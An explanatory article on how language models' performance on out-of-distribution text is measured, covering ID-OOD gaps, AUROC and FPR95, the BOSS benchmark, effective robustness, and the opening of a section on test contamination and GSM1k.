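# Out-of-distribution generalisation and detection in language models: performance gaps, AUROC and energy scores

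## Two ways to measure how a model handles unfamiliar text

A language model is a neural network that learns statistical regularities from a large body of text, usually by predicting the next word or filling in a missing one. Statisticians treat this text as a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, in which some topics and styles are common and others are rare. A new text from the same source is in-distribution (ID), and a text from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). Models tend to do worse on OOD text, often with no outward sign of trouble. Work on OOD generalisation measures how far a model's performance falls on unfamiliar text, while work on OOD detection measures how well a number computed from the model separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

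A shop wants to sort its product reviews into positive and negative. Its engineers start with a language model already trained on a large part of the web and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on several thousand hand-labelled reviews. New reviews from the same shop are ID for the resulting classifier. Tweets are shorter, contain hashtags and in-jokes, and often aren't about a product. They are OOD relative to the reviews, even though the original model may well have processed millions of tweets before fine-tuning.

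The term "OOD" means little unless we know what the text differs from. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detection methods, leaves the choice of distribution to the application. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) use the fine-tuning data as the reference point for fine-tuned models, and the source of the prompt examples for models that pick up a task from a few worked examples.

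### Kinds of unfamiliar text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found little agreement on what counts as OOD and proposed sorting the cases by what has changed. They treat each text as two bundles of features. Semantic features, φ_s, bear on the label y: words like "best" and "beautifully" in a review. Background features, φ_b, such as genre or style, do not. In symbols:

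p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b)  and  p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s)

Knowing the label gives no information about the background features and some information about the semantic ones.

A background shift is a change in the distribution of φ_b. For example, film reviews on IMDB and book reviews on GoodReads share most of their words of praise, but "book" replaces "movie". A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of φ_s, usually the appearance of a class that was absent from training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. Tweets would expose the review classifier to both shifts. A tweet praising a blender is mostly a background shift, while one asking when the shop opens is a semantic shift because neither "positive" nor "negative" is the right answer. Real data usually mix the two, and Arora and colleagues sort each pair of datasets by the shift they judge to be dominant.

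A classifier cannot assign a correct label when the class is new, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Its accuracy on such inputs is always zero, so a fall in accuracy is uninformative and only detection is worth measuring. Under a background shift, correct labels still exist, so it makes sense to measure both accuracy and detection. Detection is less clearly useful there, though, because flagging the blender tweets only creates extra work if the classifier already labels them correctly.

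Researchers also grade OOD data by its distance from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines near OOD samples as close to the training set and easily confused with ID data, and far OOD samples as distant and easy to detect. There is no fixed boundary between the two. In *OpenOOD*, near data differ from ID data only in their classes, while far data also come from an obviously different domain. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses "near" for data with similar labels and styles, and "far" for data that differ in both.

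*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) groups out-of-distribution (OOD) text by how much it differs from the news articles its classifier was trained on. Unseen news categories and tweets on similar topics count as near, film, hotel and restaurant reviews count as far, and non-English text forms a more remote group called "distinct". *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four grades, from unseen classes within a familiar category to synthetic gibberish. Gibberish is very easy to detect, so a high detection score means little unless the OOD dataset is named.

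### The ID-OOD gap

The gap is a subtraction, for one model and one metric:

absolute gap = ID performance − OOD performance

relative gap = (ID performance − OOD performance) / ID performance

Papers report either the absolute or the relative gap, often as a "drop", so readers can easily confuse the two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, fine-tuned models on eight standard language tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources with the same types of label. For instance, they tested a model trained on short film-review extracts on Amazon, Yelp and Flipkart reviews as well. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.18 on the in-distribution tests and 74.62 on the out-of-distribution tests. The absolute gap is 14.56 points and the relative gap is 16.33%. The paper's results give the relative gap.

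Some of that fall may come from the OOD datasets rather than the models. Yang and colleagues also hired people to label samples of these datasets, after showing them instructions and a few ID examples, and the people averaged 81.3. This suggests that the datasets are probably hard or noisy, so a model could lose points on them even if it transferred everything it had learned.

Calderon and colleagues turn this worry into arithmetic. Write SS for a model's score when it trains and tests on the source domain, ST for its score when it trains on the source and tests on the target, and TT for the score of a model that both trains and tests on the target. Then:

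source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The source drop is the ordinary ID-OOD gap, and the term in brackets is the difference in difficulty between the two domains. In their thought experiment, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, a gap of 15 points each time. A model trained on B would score only 80 on B, so the target drop there is 5 points and the other 10 come from B being harder. A model trained on C would score 70 on C, 5 points below the model trained on A, so poor generalisation would be an odd explanation for the 15-point gap there.

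The ordinary gap can also hide a loss in transfer. Suppose a model trained on C scores 70 there and 85 on the easier domain A. Its gap is minus 15, but a model trained on A would have scored 90, so 5 points were lost in the transfer.

Calderon and colleagues measured over 14,000 domain shifts in 21 models. In five of their seven tasks, the difference in difficulty accounted for at least three quarters of the variation in the source drop among fine-tuned models. For the two sentiment tasks it was about a third or less. Part of this relation arises because SS appears in both quantities, so the figures probably overstate the effect of difficulty somewhat. Measuring a target drop requires enough labelled target data to train on, and someone who had that data would often just use it. Most published gaps are therefore source drops, which also reflect the difficulty of the new domain.

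### From a score to an AUROC

Detection starts from an OOD score, a single number for each input. It might come from the probability a classifier gives its favoured class, or from how improbable a language model finds the text. A threshold turns the score into a decision: flag everything at or above it as OOD, let the rest through. (Some papers make low scores the suspicious ones. Flipping the sign converts one convention to the other.)

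Suppose four product reviews have unusualness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four tweets have scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. No threshold separates them perfectly, because one odd review scores higher than two of the tweets. Lowering the threshold catches more tweets and, sooner or later, flags more reviews:

| Flag scores of at least | Tweets caught | Reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 0% |
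| 8 | 25% | 0% |
| 7 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate (middle column) against the false-positive rate (right-hand column), and AUROC is the area under it. Here the curve's height is 0.5 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

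A quicker way to get the same number is to pair every tweet with every review, which makes 16 pairs, and count the pairs in which the tweet has the higher score. The tweets with scores of 7 and 8 are each higher than all four reviews. Those with scores of 4 and 5 are each higher than three reviews but lower than the one with a 6. That makes 14 correct pairs out of 16, or 0.875. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input is scored as more unusual than a random ID input. A score unrelated to whether an input is ID or OOD gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank ID inputs as more unusual than OOD inputs.

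*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) helped make AUROC the standard measure, partly because AUROC does not require researchers to choose a threshold. It also stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped, provided the sign of the score is flipped too. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, on which 0.9 and above is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good and anything under 0.6 is a fail.

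### Two meanings of FPR95

Many papers also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution text is treated as the positive class, and the field has never agreed on which to use.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) treats ID inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better under both definitions, so the difference is easy to miss.

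The two definitions give quite different FPR95 values for the same toy scores. With only four tweets and four reviews, reaching 95% means getting all four. Catching every tweet requires a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags one of the four reviews, so FPR95 is 25% by the definition in *Outlier Exposure*. Accepting every review requires a threshold above 6, which lets through the tweets that score 4 and 5, so FPR95 is 50% by Liu's definition.

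Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some published papers treat ID inputs as the positive class, some treat OOD inputs as positive, and some don't specify. FPR95 therefore can't be safely compared across papers without checking which class each one treats as positive. Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by using another name, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD.

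### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the highest tweet's score from 8 to 800 would leave the AUROC at 0.875. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues constructed hypothetical detectors with nearly the same AUROC, some with a wide gap between the two groups of scores and others with the groups close together. When the groups are close together, a slightly misplaced threshold can ruin the detector's performance, and AUROC does not reflect this risk.

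In practice, a system needs one threshold for all inputs, set before anyone knows what they will be. But benchmarks commonly evaluate each OOD dataset separately, so even a fixed-rate measure can imply a different threshold for each one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a single threshold with ODIN, a detector based on an image classifier's output probabilities, on a classifier of small photographs of objects and animals. They set the threshold so that ODIN wrongly flagged 5% of ID photographs. ODIN then missed 4.3% of the images in one OOD dataset, 11.4% in another, and 50.9% in a set of house-number images, even though its AUROC for the house numbers was 0.899, just below "excellent" on the rough scale.

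Then there is the matter of how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.20 × 9,900 = 1,980
- all alarms: 2,075, of which 95 are right, or 4.6%

Someone who checks the alarms by hand will find about 21 ordinary inputs for every unfamiliar one. Yet the detector's AUROC looks respectable. Straight lines through its single operating point give a ROC curve with an area of 0.875, the same as for the eight toy scores. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, 83% of the detector's alarms would be correct, but the AUROC would stay the same because neither error rate would change.

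Because of this problem, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. In one of their tests, a classifier trained on six news subjects received stories on two others, which made up 4.5% of the test set. The AUROC was 92% and the AUPR, with OOD as the positive class, was 56%. A random detector would have had an AUPR of about 4.5%, so this one was much better than chance, but 56% gives a more realistic idea of how useful it would be in practice. A drawback of AUPR is that it changes with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs throughout, so their AUPR figures don't apply to a setting where the ratio is one in a hundred.

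### Is detection "awareness"?

In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) put the ID-OOD gap under "OOD Generalization", and AUROC and the energy score, a detection score computed from a classifier's raw outputs, under "OOD Awareness". They say that detection metrics evaluate a model's ability to recognise that an input is OOD, but do not directly measure its performance on the task.

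That caveat is right for a mathematical reason. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio a perfect detector would compute for an input x as p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs. Neither the task nor the model's mistakes appear in this ratio, so a perfect detector would flag the blender tweets even if the classifier labelled them all correctly.

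They also ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty in image models, once by AUROC and once by how well each method identified the inputs with the most avoidable error. On one dataset the two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.18 for near OOD data and 0.04 for far OOD data. On a dataset of faces used for age estimation, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. A method's rank at detecting OOD data can therefore help predict its rank at finding avoidable errors, but not reliably.

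The word "awareness" is harder to judge. It has some justification, because the score comes from the model's own outputs or internal activations, so if it separates tweets from reviews, the model must be in a different state when it processes tweets. But the researcher computes the score, chooses the threshold and knows which inputs were OOD, and the model may not use the difference at all.

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a classifier's outputs reflect uncertainty about which known label to assign, while scores based on its internal features reflect how far those features are from the ones in training. Neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. A sentiment classifier can be uncertain whether an ambiguous product review is positive or negative, even if the review resembles its training data, and it can confidently assign one of those labels to an unrelated question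 about opening hours. In one of their demonstrations, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. A feature-distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

A low AUROC can also mean that the score missed useful information in the network. Li and colleagues found this when they restricted the distance score to the features most relevant to a particular OOD dataset, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those features required OOD examples, and features that suited one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

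One could set two conditions for calling a model aware that a text is unfamiliar. The weaker is that the model has an internal state that tracks unfamiliarity itself across many kinds of shift, not just the difference between tweets and reviews. The stronger is that this state also affects the model's behaviour, so that it hedges, asks questions or declines to answer. AUROC on a single pair of datasets tests neither condition, and whether language models meet either is an open question.

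## A product-review classifier tested on other text: the BOSS benchmark

In 2020 researchers did not know whether pretrained language models handled unfamiliar text better than the simpler models they were replacing. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models on generalisation and detection. Some, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were pretrained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Others counted words or used older network designs such as the LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time.

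The generalisation tests used seven datasets, each either split by source or paired with a similar dataset. In one test, a BERT model was trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored almost the same on new telephone conversations (81.4%), letters (82.3%) and face-to-face conversations (80.8%). On a test of sentence similarity, an LSTM's score fell by over 35% on text from a different source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

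The detection experiment used classifiers trained on short film reviews, which were then given text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and space. Low confidence in the favoured label was treated as a sign of OOD text. The models without pretraining often performed near chance or worse. At the threshold that caught 95% of the newsgroup posts, they also flagged nearly every film review. The pretrained models always beat chance, but their confidence scores for film reviews and for other text still overlapped a lot.

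Both measurements therefore favoured the pretrained models, but this shows agreement only across broad types of model. The text in the detection test had no sentiment labels, so the researchers could not compare accuracy and detection on the same text.

Two years later, Yang and colleagues found much larger gaps in GLUE-X, with an average relative drop of 20.05% across their models. A model's design mattered more than its size. ELECTRA-large did better on the OOD tests than T5-large, which has more than twice as many parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps. But the two benchmarks use different datasets, and it's hard to tell from their results how much of a gap comes from the model and how much from the choice of test data.

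### How BOSS selects its datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier researchers had mostly picked OOD datasets because they were popular. A common choice was to train on one set of film reviews and test on another, which is barely a shift at all. Their alternative, BOSS, has 20 datasets covering five tasks:

- sentiment analysis
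- toxicity detection
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and so on
- extractive question answering, which means finding the words in a passage that answer a question

Each task has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. Yuan and colleagues chose them by three rules:

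1. The ID dataset should be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task from it.
2. The OOD datasets should come from different sources and differ in meaning from the ID dataset and from each other.
3. Among the remaining candidates, the ones that cause the largest drop in performance take priority.

For the second rule, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged these lists over each dataset and measured how closely the averages of two datasets pointed in the same direction, with 100 meaning identical directions. For the third rule, they trained a model on the ID dataset and tested it on every candidate.

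### From Amazon reviews to tweets

The sentiment task is close to the shop's review classifier in the previous section. Yuan and colleagues took Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product and counted one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive. They discarded reviews with two or four stars and fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model from Google, on 10,000 reviews of each label. They then tested it on new Amazon reviews and on six other datasets. (The first version of the paper calls this model T5-large in one place and T5-base in another.)

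| Test set | Text | Labels | Average length in words | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.94 | – |
| DSC | product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63 | −4.69 |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69 | −1.75 |
| Yelp | business reviews | 3 | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25 | 1.69 |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16 | 15.78 |
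| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90 | 41.04 |
| DynaSent | adversarial sentences | 3 | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38 | 43.56 |

BOSS includes SST, SemEval and DynaSent, on which the mean gap is 33.5 points. On the three rejected datasets it is −1.6 points, so the classifier did slightly better on them than on Amazon. Results from the rejected datasets alone would suggest that the classifier generalises very well.

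The comparison is a little unfair because DSC and IMDb have no neutral reviews, which makes their reviews easier to classify. Yelp is the only rejected dataset with all three labels, and its gap is still under 2 points.

The DynaSent result is the most puzzling. DynaSent contains sentences that people and models selected or wrote because they were difficult for sentiment classifiers. By SimCSE's measure, DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp, IMDb and SST are, and it is very similar to Yelp (88.99). Yet the classifier scored 89.25% on Yelp and 47.38% on DynaSent, where guessing would score about 33%. A shift in subject matter can't explain that difference. A detector that relied on SimCSE's measure would also rank DynaSent as more familiar than IMDb, although the classifier got more than nine in ten IMDb reviews right and fewer than half of DynaSent's sentences.

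Text length could explain part of this difference. The datasets with large gaps average 14 to 20 words per text, and the rejected ones average at least 130. A long review usually gives several clues to the writer's opinion, while a short sentence may give only one, or an ambiguous one.

"Neutral" may also mean different things in different datasets. A three-star Amazon review often mixes praise and complaint, while a tweet can be neutral just because it states a fact. Some of the errors on SemEval may therefore reflect a difference in how the datasets define the label.

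### How much of the drop is difficulty?

The third rule guarantees large gaps. The table below shows the mean gap on the datasets Yuan and colleagues chose and on those they rejected, calculated from the scores in their selection experiments. The scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the last two.

| Task | ID dataset | Chosen OOD datasets | Mean gap, chosen | Mean gap, rejected |
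|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 33.5 | −1.6 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Language inference | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 43.9 | 13.4 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 42.3 | 17.9 |

Hard datasets are preferable because a test that models already pass can't show whether a new method helps. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists 14 pairs of training and test sets that are no longer much use for measuring OOD robustness, because at least one fine-tuned model scores over 90% on the ID data and loses no more than 3% on the OOD data. But choosing hard datasets also makes a BOSS gap a poor estimate of how much a classifier's performance will drop on other unfamiliar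 text.

Yuan and colleagues also relaxed their second rule for some of the hardest datasets. They dropped the question-answering dataset NaturalQuestions partly because its similarity to SQuAD was 73.5, but kept AdversarialQA, whose similarity was 96.29. They also kept AdvCivil, which has a similarity of 95.17 to Civil Comments. They made these exceptions because people had built both datasets from the ID data to expose models' weaknesses, so they expected the similarity to be high. This is reasonable for a stress test, but it also means that AdversarialQA contains harder questions about much the same passages, and the 42-point drop on it has little to do with unfamiliar subject matter.

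A performance gap can also shrink when the new data is easier. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on simulated decision problems in which the state changes with a probability between 0.5 and 1. On problems with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5, its results were at most 7% short of the best possible. The researchers point out that the new problems may be easier, because the state changes less often.

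Separating difficulty from shift in the sentiment task would require training T5-large on DynaSent and testing it on DynaSent. Calderon and colleagues' formula from the previous section would then split the 43.56-point gap into a loss from the shift and a difference in difficulty. If this second model scored 85%, it would beat the Amazon-trained model by 37.6 points, which would be the loss from the shift, and the other 5.9 points would come from DynaSent being harder than Amazon. If it scored 60%, the shift would account for 12.6 points and the difference in difficulty for 30.9.

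BOSS has no such control. DynaSent's 93,553 training examples are enough for one, and *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025) describes sentiment models trained on a mixture of DynaSent and SST. The control would work less well for SemEval or SST alone. After Yuan and colleagues' processing, they have only about 6,000 and 4,000 training examples respectively, so a low score could just mean that the model had too little training data.

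### Do improvements on familiar text carry over?

If a classifier gets better at Amazon reviews, does it also get better at tweets? Image classifiers that improve on ID data usually improve on OOD data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the OOD accuracy of many image models against their ID accuracy and found that the points lay close to a straight line. This held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relation was weaker for some shifts, including certain artificial distortions of photographs and a set of tissue images.

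Yuan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text. They produced models of varying quality by changing the model's size and the number of training steps, training examples and trainable parameters. They found three common patterns.

For sentiment, named entities and two of the three toxicity datasets, OOD performance rose linearly with ID performance, but usually more slowly. If OOD = a + b × ID with b below 1, the gap between them is (1 − b) × ID − a, which grows as ID performance improves. A growing gap can therefore accompany better performance on both kinds of text. The sentiment results fall on two lines, a shallow one for the small T5 model and a steeper one for the larger versions.

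In question answering, as ID performance improved, OOD performance rose slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the ID data, such as picking a phrase that shares words with the question, and learn more general skills later.

In language inference, OOD performance followed a V shape, falling and then recovering as in-distribution performance rose. The BOSS paper's explanation is that a model of middling ability gets good at a distracting task, such as noticing that two sentences share many words, and a better model learns to ignore it. This is plausible, but on the adversarial dataset ANLI the whole V lies between roughly 28% and 38% accuracy. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so even the best models had learned little that transferred to ANLI.

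Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, so the real relations are probably messier than the lines show.

One pair of datasets fitted none of these patterns. As models improved on Civil Comments, a set of public comments labelled as toxic or benign, they got worse on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by using a program to add typos and distracting sentences to such comments, and three people checked that the labels still applied. The researchers think better models relied more on shortcuts, such as particular words, that the alterations had removed.

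Another possible explanation is noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the label. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this combination can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions. Toxicity data is likely to be noisy because people often disagree about what counts as toxic.

A simpler explanation is that the two datasets contain different proportions of toxic comments. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues tested several models that they had not fine-tuned on Civil Comments. T0-3B scored 10.60% on Civil Comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 89.70% and 20.17%. On each dataset the two models' scores add up to about 100%, which is what would happen if T0-3B labelled nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B labelled nearly every comment benign. Toxic comments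 would then be rare in Civil Comments and common in AdvCivil, so a model could score higher on Civil Comments and lower on AdvCivil just by answering "benign" more often.

### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy, a fair test of a new method is whether its OOD accuracy is higher than its ID accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image models in 213 conditions and used a measure of this kind, called effective robustness:

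effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Here β is a curve fitted to ordinary models that gives the expected OOD accuracy at each level of ID accuracy. Suppose that for ordinary review classifiers the curve is a straight line, β(ID) = 10 + 0.5 × ID. A classifier with 90% accuracy on reviews and 55% on tweets is exactly on the line, as is one with 70% on reviews and 45% on tweets, so both have zero effective robustness. The second classifier has a smaller gap, 25 points compared with 35, but it is no more robust than the first and is less accurate on both kinds of text.

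Yuan and colleagues tested five methods intended to make fine-tuned models more robust, and found that ordinary fine-tuning was hard to beat. One method, which combined models to steer training away from shortcuts, cut accuracy on Amazon from 90.94% to 50.72% and mean accuracy on the three OOD datasets from 57.5% to 53.4%. The gap between them went from 33.5 points to −2.7. Judged by the gap alone, this method would be the best of the five for sentiment, but it made the classifier less accurate on Amazon, DynaSent and SST, and more accurate only on SemEval.

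Measuring effective robustness requires a stable relation between ID and OOD accuracy. When the relation is V-shaped, two quite different ID accuracies can correspond to the same OOD accuracy, and the predicted OOD accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary models the researcher used to fit the curve. For AdvCivil, the curve slopes downwards, so a model that improved on Civil Comments could get a positive effective robustness score while getting worse on AdvCivil, as long as its accuracy fell less than the curve predicts.

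### Small fine-tuned models against the LLMs of 2023

Yuan and colleagues also tested three large language models (LLMs): OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and Meta's LLaMA-7B. They didn't fine-tune these models but prompted them with instructions, either alone or with a few worked examples from the ID dataset (in-context learning). The next table compares text-davinci-003, given such examples, with the small fine-tuned models.

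| Task | Fine-tuned: ID | Fine-tuned: mean OOD | davinci-003: ID | davinci-003: mean OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Language inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

(The paper's first version gives two different sets of toxicity scores for the small model. These are the ones it uses in the comparison with LLMs.)

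The fine-tuned models scored higher than the LLM on ID data in every task, but the LLM had the higher OOD average in four of the five. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning a small model when ID data is plentiful and prompting an LLM for OOD text. Making the fine-tuned model larger helped only a little with sentiment. T5-3B, which has roughly four times as many parameters as T5-large, averaged 58.7% on the three OOD datasets.

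Named entities are the exception, and here too the gap can mislead. The LLM's gap was 0.1 points and the fine-tuned model's was 25.7, but the fine-tuned model did better on all three OOD datasets. The LLM's gap was small because its ID score was low. LLaMA-7B, tested without examples, scored below 0.5 out of 100 on every named-entity dataset, so its gap was close to zero.

The experiments also partly control for difficulty. For some datasets, Yuan and colleagues replaced the Amazon examples in the prompt with examples from the OOD dataset's own training data. This should have raised scores if the mismatch between the examples and the test text were causing the gap. It made little difference in the sentiment task, where the mean OOD score of gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 72.5% to 73.6%, while those of text-davinci-003 and LLaMA-7B fell by 2.1 and 1.2 points.

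Calderon and colleagues' formula also applies here if we treat the source of the prompt examples as the training domain. The gap for gpt-3.5-turbo was 15.2 points, of which 1.1 came from using examples from a different domain than the test data and 14.1 from the OOD datasets being harder. The difference in difficulty was 13.0 points for text-davinci-003 and 33.2 for LLaMA-7B.

If the datasets were 13 or 14 points harder for T5-large too, the shift would account for about 20 points of its 33.5-point gap. If they were 33 points harder, as for LLaMA-7B, the shift would account for almost none of it. These figures may overstate the difficulty, because a few examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training on a dataset. I think difficulty and shift both contribute, but nobody can work out the proportions without training T5-large on the target data.

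Yuan and colleagues warn that it isn't clear which datasets are OOD for the LLMs, because the models were trained on enormous amounts of public text that may have included the test datasets. A high score from any of the LLMs could therefore come partly from memory. Yuan and colleagues consider a shift confirmed only when the test text appeared after the model's training data had been collected. Some later work assumes that the test data is OOD, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly does for its two benchmarks. Another approach is to write new problems or alter old ones, as in the tests of reasoning models in the next section.

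### Later tests of the same questions

These LLMs are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Kumar and Mishra still listed BOSS among the notable OOD benchmarks for LLMs in 2025, but newer studies have raised doubts about how widely its conclusions apply.

One reason to doubt the advice to prompt LLMs for OOD text is that BOSS mostly compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones. The prompted models' advantage could come from their size and pretraining. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on the same LLMs, using artificial languages defined by formal rules. Fine-tuning did better on ID strings for most models, and the two methods were almost equal on OOD strings. Artificial languages are very different from product reviews, but this result suggests that prompting itself did not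 make the LLMs in BOSS more robust.

BOSS is also limited in the kind of shift it tests. It moves a model from one labelled dataset to another, while chatbot users change what they ask and how they phrase it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes benchmarks like BOSS as task-specific and instead measures natural changes in users' prompts, without needing labels.

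The most direct challenge is to the idea that a model has a general level of robustness at all. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 or fewer examples from one of two language-inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI. They tested each model on seven other datasets at many points during training. For each OOD dataset d and each point t, they calculated how far the model's score was from what its ID score would predict:

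residual(d, t) = OOD score(d, t) − predicted OOD score(d, t)

This is close to effective robustness, except that the prediction comes from the same model at other points in its training. They then checked whether the residuals for one OOD dataset rose and fell with those for another, as they consistently should if robustness were a single general quality. Some pairs of datasets had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Neither larger models nor a different training dataset produced a clear trend.

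The final scores are irregular in the same way. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model scored 89.0% on that dataset and the largest OLMo2 model scored 87.4%, where guessing would score 50%. OLMo2 did better on ANLI, with 68.3% to OPT's 53.0%, but OPT did better on SciTail, a set of science questions recast as inference problems, with 74.7% to OLMo2's 53.7%.

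## Reasoning models tested on altered and new problems

BOSS has a clear ID dataset for its small models because Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned those models themselves. Outsiders have no such dataset for a model that a company has trained on much of the internet. For example, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems, in 2021. The problems, their solutions and many adapted versions are public, so any later model may have trained on them. Only the developer can check. The usual precaution is to delete training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

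Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data. As well as inflating scores, it makes the ID-OOD gap hard to define, because outsiders can't tell which test problems are ID and which are OOD. Researchers have three substitutes:

- They write new problems that resemble a well-known test, or alter the old ones, and compare the scores.
- They train a model on artificial tasks, so that they know what it has practised.
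- They design a test unlike anything the model is likely to have met.

Most of the models in these experiments write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A reasoning model is one whose training encourages long chains of thought.

### GSM1k: new problems in an old style

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write a new equivalent of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from language models. The researchers then discarded some problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched GSM8K's. The resulting dataset, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, which the researchers initially kept private.

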